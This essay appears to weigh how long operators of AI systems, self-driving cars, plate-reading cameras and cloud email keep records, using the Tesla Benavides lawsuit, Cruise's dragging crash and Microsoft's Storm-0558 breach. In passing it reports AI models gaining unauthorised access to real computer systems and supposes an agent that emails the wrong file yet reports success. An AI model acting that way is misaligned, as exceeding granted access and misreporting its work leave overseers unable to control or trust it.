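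Companies know that a court or regulator can demand whatever they store, so they may store less. In 2025, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would normally have deleted. OpenAI told zero-retention customers in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that the order did not affect them because their data had never been stored. A customer worried about lawsuits could conclude that zero retention is the safer choice.

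Competition also gives companies a reason to record less. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* quotes a risk report in which Anthropic predicted that its 30-day rule "will be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". Anthropic also saw a risk to its business, especially if competitors did not adopt a similar rule. But customers' complaints that summer were mostly about Anthropic holding their data, so companies may record less even if no regulator ever asks for anything.

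The argument is weaker for cars. Self-driving companies need detailed recordings to improve their software, and NHTSA notes that their vehicles tend to have advanced recording equipment. NHTSA also made it harder to escape the order by recording less, because companies must report a crash however they learn of it, including from a news story or a lawsuit. But a carmaker whose cars send back little data will hear about fewer crashes, so some incentive to record less remains. The best remedy is probably to set a legal minimum for what companies record, since requiring only disclosure favours those that know the least about their own products.

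### When the operator is under investigation

An operator facing a recall or a lawsuit may have reason to hope that nobody finds the fault. The argument that only the operator can interpret its records then fails, because the operator would be judging its own case. Tesla, for example, has disputed with crash victims what its data showed, and Flock has changed what its access logs contain while under public criticism. Trade secrecy does not justify withholding records from investigators either, although it can justify keeping the details out of a published report. The fear of discouraging future recording cannot justify withholding records that already exist, and the urgent problem is to stop the operator from deleting them.

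The risk of theft and customer confidentiality are still good reasons to leave the records with the operator, because the customers whose files appear in the logs may have done nothing wrong. Investigators can address both concerns by removing names and reading the records on a secure system. None of the five arguments justifies denying investigators access altogether.

Carmakers reply that regulators already have enough power. The Alliance points out that NHTSA can investigate defects and order recalls, that manufacturers file other safety reports and that drivers can complain directly. NHTSA agrees that crash reports are only one of its sources, and it can order companies to answer specific questions. But it has to know which questions to ask, and the Level 2 reports that the Alliance wants to end have helped it decide what to investigate. IIHS (2026), the insurers' research group, calls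 the order behind these reports the only national crash-reporting requirement of its kind.

AI developers offer voluntary cooperation. OpenAI says customers can choose to share records to support an investigation into abuse. After Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, it said it planned to work with METR, an independent evaluation group, on a review. An invited reviewer may see more than a regulator with a narrow legal order. However, the company chooses the reviewer, agrees the scope and can decide not to invite anyone.

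## The case for collecting and keeping less

Outside overseers and operators disagree about who should read the records, but both want someone to keep them. Civil liberties groups and other critics of surveillance would rather many of the records did not exist. Different critics stress different parts of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Stored records outlast the purpose for which someone collected them, and often the people who promised to respect that purpose.
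2. AI removes the human labour that once limited how much of the data anyone could read.
3. People who can read the records gain leverage over the people whom the records describe.
4. Therefore, the only reliable safeguard is not to hold the records.

Records outlast the promises made about them. They remain when a company gets a new owner, a police chief retires or voters elect a government with different priorities. *Caveat Usor*, by the social scientist Zuboff, begins with an early fight over this problem. In 2011, Spain's data protection agency took up the cause of 90 people who claimed a "right to be forgotten" because Google's search results kept bringing up old information about them.

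### AI and the cost of reading

In *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying*, the security researcher Schneier (2023) uses "surveillance" for recording where people go, whom they meet and what they buy, and "spying" for learning what they say. Computers made surveillance cheap long ago, but spying still needed people to listen to conversations and understand them. Schneier predicted that AI would take over this work, since it can summarise an hour-long meeting or sort millions of conversations by topic.

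Amazon's shopping assistant handled 3 million tokens a minute on a sale day, and about 9,000 people would have had to read without a break to keep up.

Stored data also lets whoever reads it search the past without a suspect in mind. One of Schneier's examples is listing every red sedan that used a road in the past month. Another is finding pairs of phones that approached each other, switched off, and came back on an hour later while moving apart, which might indicate a secret meeting.

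Some of this may already be happening. In August 2026 the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.), a campaign group, said that Flock's new AI tools let police guess whom a driver knows, where the driver is going and why. Schneier concedes that such software misses important things and gets others wrong. But a wrong guess about a driver's friends can still lead police to visit the driver's home.

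### Behavioural data as a source of profit and power

Zuboff's theory of "surveillance capitalism" explains why companies want so much data. Web companies found that they were collecting more data about people's behaviour than they needed to run their services. They used the surplus to predict what people would do and sold the predictions, mainly to advertisers. Better predictions need more data, so the companies had a reason to track more parts of people's lives. Zuboff (2022), in *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy*, blames American democracy for standing aside while a handful of start-ups grew into trillion-dollar companies this way.

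Companies' power over customers comes from what Zuboff calls epistemic inequality, the gap between what people know and what companies know about them. A company can use its knowledge to influence customers who cannot see what it knows or how it uses that information.

Zuboff (2019), in *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action*, insists that surveillance capitalism is an economic creation, so voters and legislators can restrict or even outlaw it. The same argument applies well to sensor data that an AI system doesn't need in order to operate. For example, a robotaxi needs cameras to drive, but it can do so without keeping last month's cabin video.

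The theory fits operators that rely on advertising much better than those that can charge for their service directly. A robotaxi company can make its money from fares, and an AI developer can charge businesses for each request, so neither has to sell predictions about people. Google, by contrast, once used the contents of Gmail messages to choose advertisements. Schneier thinks the reason it stopped was almost certainly that the keywords were of little use to marketers. That is a guess, but if it is right, better AI would remove Google's reason for restraint.

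### How the records could help a small group seize power

Some recent works focus less on advertising than on control of the state. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists loss of privacy among the factors that might speed up the concentration of power, partly because more data about individuals makes AI better at predicting and persuading them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says that authoritarian governments could use AI to search vast amounts of data for dissenters. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a sharp fall in the money and labour needed for mass surveillance, and warns that states with no authoritarian history also expand such surveillance.

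Anyone who seizes power normally needs many people to watch, report and arrest opponents, and some of those people may refuse. A small group with capable AI would need fewer people. In a footnote to *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) imagines a highly centralised AI police force that could reliably suppress any resistance. Such a force could use years of stored conversations and travel records to identify targets immediately.

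Surveillance could help a ruling group stay in power. *The AI Risk Spectrum* suggests that many moral advances might never have happened if past rulers had had perfect surveillance and automated enforcement. Reformers often start as a small, unpopular minority, and such rulers could have found them early.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that better surveillance could also expose a group plotting a coup. Whether it does depends on who the plotters are. A government's monitoring might catch army officers who plan to overthrow it, but it would probably not catch a president who controls the monitoring. A record of what the president's staff had asked their AI systems to do might expose the plot, if someone independent held that record. So the theory supports deleting records about the public and keeping records about the powerful. It is only a theory, and nobody knows how much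 difference stored data would make to a takeover, which also needs soldiers and money.

### Why critics distrust added safeguards

Operators usually respond to criticism by adding controls. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in June 2025 that controls could not make Flock's plate-reading network safe and that the only reliable update was "no network at all". Officers who have to give a reason for a search can type "investigation", and those who have to give a case number can reuse an old one. The access log does not show whether the entry is true. Automatic alerts come after the search, and they rely on police departments to investigate themselves. A strict local policy does not bind the other agencies that share the network, and local officers may not follow it either. Austin had one of the country's most restrictive programmes, yet the city's own audit found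 systematic failures to comply.

The American Civil Liberties Union's *Despite New Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* (2026) reports that a filter Flock introduced in June 2025 to block improper searches accepted "hehehe" as a reason. Flock then replaced the text box with a menu, which gave officers a list of acceptable reasons to choose from. Flock also says that its audit tool has helped uncover more misuse. The ACLU replies that nobody knows how many officers misuse the system, so the tool could be catching 95% of them or 5%.

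This argument is strong against any control that relies on the honesty of the person searching, but weaker against controls that give the decision to someone else. EFF itself wants police to get a judge's warrant, at a minimum, before they search historic plate data for particular vehicles, a requirement that only makes sense if some historic data still exists.

In August 2026 Flock cut its default retention period from 30 days to seven, though police agencies can choose a longer one. The ACLU recommends 48 hours. At Flock's reported rate of 20 billion scans a month, its network would hold about 4.7 billion scans under a seven-day rule and 1.3 billion under a 48-hour rule.

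Nearly all of these scans are of cars the police are not looking for. EFF reports that fewer than 0.02% of Austin's 75 million scans produced a hit. The hit rate somewhat understates the data's value, because police also search old scans after a crime. But Flock says that roughly 90% of searches happen within a week of the scan, so a seven-day limit would interfere with few of them. The other 10% may include unusually serious cases.

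For older cases, Flock offers "Evidence Mode", which preserves data when an officer links a search to a case number. The ACLU would accept this if police kept only results that might be evidence in a specific investigation, but it fears that a single nationwide search could preserve every record it covers.

EFF's *Too Little Too Late* (2026) objects that nothing stops Flock from reversing its reforms if police customers start moving to a competitor, and calls for legal limits. Deletion protects old records against such a reversal better than access controls do. Relaxing access rules makes years of stored records easier to read, but lengthening the retention period doesn't restore records the company has already deleted. However, deletion doesn't limit what the cameras record in the future, which is a reason to remove them as well.

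### Bostrom's case for more monitoring

Bostrom considers a world in which someone discovers an easy way to destroy a city with materials available everywhere. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would want to use it and that no punishment could deter them. Among eight billion people, that would be over 8,000 potential attackers. States could survive only by intercepting almost everyone who began to prepare an attack.

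Bostrom illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings in real time and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both people and AI watch the officers for abuse. If the price fell to a hypothetical level of about $140 per person per year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1% of global GDP.

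Waiting for the danger to appear before building the system might not work, because building it would take years and the warning could come only hours or days before an attack. Bostrom therefore considers building it in advance and leaving most of it unused.

Bostrom admits that this would create the means for "turnkey totalitarianism". It could protect despots from rebellion, help an intolerant majority impose its views and make people afraid to say anything unusual. He explicitly does not judge whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an online critique, at one point treats the proposal as Bostrom's plan, and a commenter rightly objected that Bostrom offers only one consideration in its favour.

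Ćirković warns in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that growing surveillance could radicalise more people and so create more potential attackers. The main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, which is weak evidence. Bostrom's reasoning also suggests that the effect would be modest. Nobody knows, even to within a factor of ten, how many attackers a catastrophe would require, so halving the number of potential attackers might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%. Doubling it would presumably add a similar amount, so surveillance would have to radicalise people on a huge scale to cancel out its benefits.

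A better reply is that Bostrom's argument gives little support to keeping the sensor data that companies hold today. A robotaxi's cameras cannot see into a home laboratory. The panopticon would also work mainly by watching people as they act, so its operators could delete most recordings soon afterwards, although some plots would become visible only over weeks. Chatbot conversations are a harder case because an attacker might ask for help in them, and Anthropic's 30-day rule exists partly to catch patterns across many requests. Bostrom also suggests starting with narrower measures, such as tracking dangerous materials and checking the backgrounds of laboratory staff, which do not require an archive of everyone's journeys.

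### Which records the argument covers

The critics' premises are about people, so they give little reason to delete records that describe only machines. Brake timings may give a regulator leverage over the carmaker, but oversight is meant to do that. The critics' claim that reading records gives the reader power is therefore a reason to keep these records.

A car's travel history can identify its owner even after names are removed, so it is still a record about a person and not just a machine. A record should be treated as personal if someone could link it to a person by combining it with other data.

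Access logs identify people, but they need different treatment from license plate scans because they can reveal misuse by those with power over the data. EFF obtained records of more than 12 million searches by over 3,900 agencies, made between December 2024 and October 2025, and found hundreds related to political demonstrations. If the agencies had deleted their access logs after 30 days along with the plate scans, EFF could not have found most of them. EFF is right that a log cannot prevent an improper search, but its investigation shows that logs can help people find such searches afterwards.

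| Record | Whom it could expose | What early deletion could destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Brake timing and software version | Almost nobody, if stored without the trip's time and place | Evidence of a fault across a fleet |
| Street video from a robotaxi | Pedestrians and other drivers | Proof that the software missed someone |
| Plate scan | The car's owner or driver | Proof that the camera misread the plate |
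| An AI agent's messages and tool results | The user and anyone they mention | The reason the agent made a mistake |
| Access log | The person who searched, and sometimes the target | Evidence of misuse |

### What deletion destroys

A compromise that quickly deletes everything except the recordings around an incident mostly saves the failures that the system detected. If a robotaxi fails to detect a pedestrian and passes within inches, it does not brake or raise an alarm, so the system deletes the recording along with thousands of uneventful ones. The same problem arises when an agent emails the wrong file and reports success.

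Exceptions for evidence also depend on who decides what counts as evidence. If police stop an innocent driver because a camera misread a plate, the image may be the best proof of the error. A driver who finds a lawyer a week later would be too late under a 48-hour deletion rule, unless the police had already saved the image.

Operators could keep a small random sample of ordinary records, which would work well for common errors. If a camera misreads one plate in a hundred, a sample of 10,000 images should contain about 100 misreadings. But if a car makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 crossings, a sample of 10,000 crossings would contain only about one.

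An operator with something to hide can delete records early and call it a privacy measure. A law that sets a retention period for each kind of record would make this harder than a general instruction to keep less would. The law could also let affected people demand that the operator preserve a recording. For example, a pedestrian may know about a near miss that the car never detected, but would have to ask before the recording is deleted.

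## Do the records show what went wrong? Evidence from vehicles

Deleting a record hampers investigators only if the record could have explained the failure. Vehicles are a good test of whether records can explain failures, because police and federal agencies routinely examine serious crashes, and lawsuits force companies to disclose details they would not otherwise publish.

### What cars have to record

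Nearly all new American cars contain an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of data around a crash. US law does not require one, but Part 563 of the federal vehicle regulations lists what any installed recorder must save. The recorder has to save data when an airbag fires or when the car's speed changes by about 5 mph within 0.15 seconds.

The list has 15 compulsory fields. The recorder stores speed, accelerator position and braking twice a second for the five seconds before the crash. During the impact, it measures the change in speed 100 times a second for up to a quarter of a second. Other fields cover the driver's seat belt, the airbags and whether the recorder finished saving the file.

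A five-second recording often misses the start of the driver's mistake. In December 2024 NHTSA, the road safety regulator, issued a rule that lengthens the recording to 20 seconds and raises the rate to ten readings a second, increasing the readings per field from about 10 to about 200. As issued, the rule gave most manufacturers until September 2027 to comply, and older cars will keep the shorter recording.

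None of the 15 fields covers whether driver assistance was on or what it detected. A car can also hit a pedestrian without triggering the recorder, because a person is usually too light to change the car's speed by 5 mph.

A separate UN rule for automated driving, Regulation 157, covers cars that can keep their lane on a motorway without the driver watching the road. It requires them to carry a "data storage system for automated driving". The EU and Japan apply the regulation, but the US does not. The system adds an entry when the driver switches the automation on or off or overrides it, and when the car asks the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre, detects a collision or develops a serious fault. Each entry gives the event, the reason for it and the time to the second. The system takes no regular readings between these events. It must have room for at least 2,500 entries,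 or roughly six months of use.

These entries can show whether the driver or the software was in control, which is often the first thing the two sides dispute, but not why the software failed to brake.

### What manufacturers collect by choice

Manufacturers collect much richer data, mainly to improve their software, though some have also sold driving data. *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) describes what a Tesla does after a crash. The car's computer gathers the relevant data into a package that Tesla calls a snapshot, compresses it and sends it to the company wirelessly. Tesla's servers unpack the files and index them under two numbers, one for the car's Autopilot computer and one for the trip. Engineers can then make an "augmented video" that shows what the car's systems were detecting, processing and commanding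 before the crash.

| | US event data recorder | UN data storage system | Tesla's snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Optional, but the law sets the contents | Compulsory for cars approved under Regulation 157 | Tesla's own choice |
| When it saves data | Airbag or sudden change in speed | Whenever control changes, and at certain other events | After a crash |
| Level of detail | 5 seconds at 2 readings a second, rising to 20 seconds at 10 | One entry per event, timed to the second | Camera footage and the software's own data |
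| What it can help establish | What the driver and the car did | Who was in control | What the software detected and how it responded |
| Who has the first copy | Whoever has the car | Whoever has the car | The car, then Tesla |

### Benavides v. Tesla

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. McGee dropped a phone and looked down to find it. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the car was going about 62 mph when it went through the intersection where the road ended. The car hit a parked SUV, killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

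The car uploaded its snapshot immediately. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that Tesla's servers automatically confirmed receipt, after which the car marked its own copy for deletion. This was standard practice for Teslas. Within moments of the crash, Tesla therefore had the only copy that anyone could read without specialist help.

About two months later, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. One of them, the Autopilot unit, still contained the deleted snapshot. A technician copied some data onto the investigator's thumb drive and said the data was corrupted. The technician later stated that nobody had switched on the Autopilot unit, but Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that the unit had transmitted data during the visit. An expert for the plaintiffs testified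 that switching the unit on starts automatic processes, such as software updates, that could have overwritten the snapshot.

Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla in 2021, and Angulo sued in 2022. In May 2023 their lawyers asked for the crash data and an augmented video. Tesla had the forward camera footage and some diagnostic logs, but it did not find the snapshot when it searched its index under both identification numbers, and it concluded that the car had never sent one. In March 2024 a magistrate judge told Tesla to hand over any further data, and in May the company told the court that it had none.

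That August, the plaintiffs' lawyers obtained the two computers from the Highway Patrol, which had kept them for five years. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot unit to see what was there. A hacker the lawyers had hired, known online as greentheonly, objected that anyone who wanted to destroy the evidence would suggest exactly that. In October, the hacker examined a forensic copy of the unit's memory and within minutes found the snapshot's data and confirmation that Tesla had received it.

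Tesla then admitted that the snapshot had been on its servers all along. The plaintiffs accused the company of hiding and trying to destroy the evidence, and asked Judge Beth Bloom to rule against Tesla without a trial on whether the car was defective. Bloom refused in April 2025. She found that Tesla had been negligent but was "not persuaded" that it had withheld the data wilfully or deliberately tried to destroy evidence. She also noted that the plaintiffs now had the data and three months to prepare for trial. She ordered Tesla to pay the costs of recovering and analysing it.

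Bloom wrote that the standard for bad faith is exceptionally high and that the plaintiffs had not met it, so her finding does not prove that the failure was innocent. Thadani and Siddiqui report that an Autopilot engineer testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken deliberate steps to delete the server copy. That testimony is hard to reconcile with the court's order, which states that Tesla had the snapshot the whole time. In its request for a new trial, Tesla (2025) argued that the plaintiffs' own experts had confirmed that the relevant data was not deleted or corrupted.

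In a separate Florida lawsuit, another judge did find wilful misconduct. In an October 2025 order quoted by CleanTechnica (2025), the judge found that Tesla had deliberately disregarded two earlier orders to produce evidence. The dispute was about reports from Tesla's own vehicle tests. According to Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, Tesla's lawyers wrote in June 2025 that they could not locate any, though the company had thousands. Tesla handed over 123,000 pages of reports, photos and other test documents the following month.

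The outcome of the Benavides case is worrying even if Tesla made an honest mistake. The plaintiffs got the snapshot only because the police had kept the computers, nobody had overwritten the deleted files, and the lawyers found someone who could read them. The hacker told the Post that Tesla has since tightened its controls and that the same recovery would not be possible after a crash today.

### How each side read the snapshot

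In the augmented video, the software detects a vehicle about 170 feet away and then a pedestrian about 116 feet away. The plaintiffs also argued that other log data showed the car's radar had detected the SUV from more than 350 feet away.

At 62 mph, a car covers about 91 feet a second. It needs about 160 feet to stop under hard braking on a dry road (0.8 g). If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react to a warning, the car travels 136 feet before braking begins.

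| Detection | Time before impact | If the car had braked fully at once | If it had only warned the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUV, by radar, at 350 feet (plaintiffs' figure) | 3.8 seconds | It could have stopped | It could have stopped |
| Vehicle, in the video, at 170 feet | 1.9 seconds | It could have stopped, just | It would have hit the SUV at about 55 mph |
| Pedestrian, in the video, at 116 feet | 1.3 seconds | It would have crashed at about 33 mph | The driver would not have braked in time |

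On these figures, a warning would have come too late if the car could not recognise the obstacle until 170 feet, but it might have prevented the crash if the radar reading at 350 feet was good enough to act on. Whether it was good enough depends on how often the radar gave similar readings for harmless objects such as road signs. To find out, investigators would need data from many ordinary trips, not just a snapshot of one crash.

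Tesla's lawyer told the jury that the video helped the company, because it showed that McGee would have had time to react. Less than two seconds is not much time, but an attentive driver would not have had to wait for the software to detect the SUV. McGee drove the road every week and knew about the stop sign. In its request for a new trial, Tesla added that McGee's hands were on the wheel for the last 20 seconds and that a foot on the accelerator was overriding the cruise control. In the last 75 seconds, the car gave one audible alert and four visual ones, including a message that it would not brake while the driver was pressing the accelerator. Tesla argued that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash.

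The plaintiffs pointed out that the software detected the obstacle, planned a path through it and never warned McGee that the road was ending. They also blamed Tesla for letting drivers use Autopilot on a road it was not designed for, and for not making sure that they paid attention.

Both readings are consistent with the data. The snapshot established what the software detected and what McGee's hands and foot were doing, but data of this kind can't determine what a car should do when its driver is pressing the accelerator towards a parked SUV.

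An ordinary event data recorder would have preserved mainly the evidence that supports Tesla's argument. It would have shown the speed, the use of the accelerator and the lack of braking, but nothing about the SUV or the planned path. The legal minimum in the US therefore preserves evidence against drivers much better than evidence against software.

In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the blame on McGee and 33% on Tesla. Tesla has to pay more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*. It is unclear how much the missing data influenced the jury. Bloom ruled that Tesla's handling of the data could not justify punitive damages, but she let the plaintiffs argue that it showed "consciousness of guilt" about the alleged defects. Tesla complains that one of the plaintiffs' experts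 told the press that the jury had punished a cover-up.

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued in its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that the verdict would discourage companies from introducing new safety features. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also backed Tesla, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. In August, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending.

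### The 2026 crash in Texas

On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 crashed through the wall of a house in Katy, Texas, and killed Martha Avila, who was 76. The driver blamed the car and, according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*, told police that he had passed out while using Autopilot.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, published its first findings on 15 July. Its *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) identifies the system as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a more advanced Tesla product that still requires an attentive driver. Data recovered from the car indicated that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit.

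Here the data corrected a false impression that could have damaged Tesla, so manufacturers have their own reasons to want reliable records. But a pedal reading can't show why someone pressed the pedal. A driver who had passed out might have pressed it unintentionally. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter two weeks before the NTSB published its findings.

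Covering Katy, a local news site, reports that Tesla released its own account of the data four days after the crash in Katy. In the Benavides case, the plaintiffs waited more than a year for data that Tesla already had, and eventually recovered it themselves. Two crashes seven years apart are weak evidence of a pattern, and Tesla's systems may have improved in the meantime. Still, a company with sole custody of the data can publish quickly when the data helps it, and outsiders can't tell whether it would be as quick otherwise. The NTSB could check Tesla's account of the Katy crash, but it investigates few crashes in this depth. *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room* (Condon, 2026) counts only 46 special investigations by NHTSA into Tesla's driver-assistance technology over the past decade.

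### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had a recording of its 2 October 2023 crash in San Francisco from the start. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The car's software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to review its response, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day. Cruise intended to rely on the video to show officials what had happened. In several meetings with officials, connection problems interrupted the video, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The department said it learned about the dragging from another government agency. It suspended Cruise's driverless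 permits three weeks after the crash.

Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. In 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. Later that year it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and agreed to a $500,000 fine.

The records worked very well as evidence about the car, letting engineers reconstruct both the second movement and the software error that caused it. The regulators needed either the complete file or someone willing to tell them what was in it, so more recording would not have helped them. A rule requiring the operator to hand over the full video, from first contact until the car was switched off, would have revealed the dragging even if every employee had stayed silent.

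### What the national crash reports can show

Cruise filed its reports under NHTSA's Standing General Order, which requires companies to report crashes involving self-driving cars and Level 2 driver assistance. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that the agency's older reports were not enough because manufacturers filed them only four times a year, and only when someone claimed that a defect had caused a death or injury. The older reports also did not identify which vehicles had driver assistance.

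NHTSA has amended the order three times. The latest amendment took effect on 16 June 2025.

| | Before the amendment | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with a death, a hospital trip or an injured pedestrian or cyclist | Report within one day, update within ten | Report within five days |
| Level 2 car towed away, with no injury or airbag | Report within five days | No report |
| Minor crash of a self-driving car | Always report | Report if damage will probably exceed $1,000, or if the car hit something or crashed alone |
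| Several companies connected to one crash | Each reports | Usually only one reports |
| Month with no crashes | Confirm that there were none | No report |

NHTSA's estimate of the time companies spend on these reports has fallen by almost 40%. The agency decided that one-day reports were not worth the trouble because its staff often did not follow them up for several days. It also observed that most companies contact it immediately about noteworthy crashes. That is a reasonable point about speed, but Cruise also contacted officials promptly and left out the most important fact.

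A more basic problem is that a company only has to report the crashes it hears about. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that manufacturers differ widely in how much data their cars record and transmit. Some learn about a crash almost immediately, while others may learn about it only if the owner complains. Even then, the owner may not mention that driver assistance was on.

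Suppose two manufacturers' fleets each have 100 reportable crashes in a year. One manufacturer receives an automatic signal from 95 of them, while the other learns of 30 from customers and lawyers. The second manufacturer's cars would look about three times as safe, even though both fleets performed equally well.

Differences in how much data cars send back may have skewed NHTSA's crash counts. When NHTSA first published the counts in June 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 Level 2 crashes and Honda for 90, though Honda had about six million equipped cars on American roads and Tesla about 830,000. Tesla's system may have been more dangerous, or its drivers may have used it more. Tesla's cars also sent back far more data, so the company may have learned about more of its crashes. The crash reports alone aren't enough to separate these explanations.

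Unverified first reports may also stay incomplete or wrong, because companies must pass on new information they receive but don't have to look for it. NHTSA warns against treating the data as a representative sample of all crashes.

Consumer Reports objects to companies redacting their crash narratives, and it also wants to close the gap for crashes that companies never hear about. It cites the NTSB's investigation of two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise system. Ford had programmes that collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but it had not designed them to transmit crash data. It learned about a death in San Antonio two weeks later from a social media post, and about the other crash, in Philadelphia, a month later, when NTSB investigators contacted it.

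Consumer Reports suggests that any manufacturer technically able to monitor its vehicles should be required to identify and report crashes. This would remove some of the incentive not to look for crashes. It would work well for a company like Ford, which already receives data from its cars, but a manufacturer could still avoid the requirement by selling cars that transmit no data.

### Waymo and the school buses

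The order covers crashes, so it misses dangerous driving that doesn't cause one. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off, which is illegal throughout the US. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus. The school district in Austin, Texas, then found 19 cases in recordings from the cameras its buses carry to catch drivers who pass them illegally.

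Waymo recalled the software on more than 3,000 cars in December. In a recall of this kind, the company sends out an update and the cars stay on the road. The Austin district reported further violations after the update, and the NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026.

Waymo's cars drive using cameras all around the vehicle, so every one of these buses had almost certainly been in view. But nothing prompts a car that misjudges a stopped bus to flag the trip, and stored footage is useful only once someone knows what to search for. The school district knew about the violations because it had cameras built to catch them. After the district reported the first cases, Waymo could search any footage it still had for similar ones.

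The district could also use its cameras to check the repair without relying on Waymo. Many school buses elsewhere have no such cameras, so Waymo's own recordings may be the only evidence of how often its cars did the same thing on those routes.

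## Do logs reveal incidents in time? Evidence from cloud and AI services

Some cloud and AI companies have taken weeks or months to notice incidents that their own logs had captured. They should have an easier time than carmakers, because their logs are mostly text and are already on a server where software can search them. But in June 2023 Microsoft learned from the US State Department that someone was reading the department's email, much as Waymo learned from a school district what to look for in its footage.

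### How the State Department caught Storm-0558

In May 2023, hackers whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began reading mail on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and private experts, links the group to the Chinese government. The victims included 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts. The hackers read the mail of the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

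The hackers used a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. Microsoft's mail servers accept digital passes signed with one of the company's keys, so the hackers could make their own passes without knowing anyone's password. The key should have worked only for personal accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it open business and government mailboxes too.

Nothing blocked the forged passes, but using them left entries in MailItemsAccessed, a log of access to mailboxes. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, later imitated the theft as closely as it could and concluded that the hackers could not have avoided creating these entries.

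The State Department's security staff had three years of experience with odd access to mailboxes. They had worked out which programs normally opened the department's mail and written a rule, known internally as "Big Yellow Taxi", that raised an alert when the pattern changed. On 16 June 2023 they saw several alerts. The activity could have been innocent, and the rule had produced false alarms before, so they rated it a moderate event, but they looked into it and contacted Microsoft the same day. Microsoft took another ten days to discover that hackers were using forged tokens.

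### Why the other victims had no log

The State Department could read MailItemsAccessed because it had bought G5, a more expensive Microsoft licence for government agencies. Few, if any, of the other victims had a similar licence. After the attack, Microsoft switched on the better logging for the victims it had identified, but this captured only later activity. Microsoft had never collected the earlier entries, so it couldn't give them to the Commerce Department.

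Commerce therefore had to rely on Microsoft's changing account of the theft. Microsoft first reported that the hackers had taken data on 21 June. According to audit logs it supplied later, the first access was on 6 June, ten days before the State Department raised the alarm. Commerce asked for the internal logs from which Microsoft had drawn some of its information, but received only part of the data, too little for a complete assessment.

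British investigators had the same trouble checking what Microsoft told them about earlier activity, because the victims there did not have the log either. On Microsoft's initial advice, the investigators spent two days collecting victims' phones and other devices to test a theory that turned out to be wrong.

Even if nobody watches the log, it can show a victim after a theft which messages the thieves opened. A customer who did not already have the log cannot buy past entries after learning of the theft. This weakens an argument Microsoft could make, that most customers would have gained little from the log. The Board heard that few organisations analysed it in detail, because it is so large, and that smaller ones would find this difficult.

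The logs that did exist may also have covered too short a period. Microsoft dated the start of the intrusion to 15 May, but the Board heard that it might have begun earlier, given the standard practice of keeping logs for 30 days. Thirty days before the State Department's call was 17 May, so logs of an earlier break-in could have been deleted before anyone checked them.

Microsoft's records of its own key were worse. The company investigated 46 theories about how the hackers had obtained it, from a dishonest employee to a quantum computer, but had no logs that could settle the question. In September 2023 it published a post saying that the key had probably leaked in a file that a system saved when it crashed. Microsoft soon realised that it had found no such file containing the key, but it did not correct the post until March 2024, so its customers believed for six months that it knew how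 the hackers had got in.

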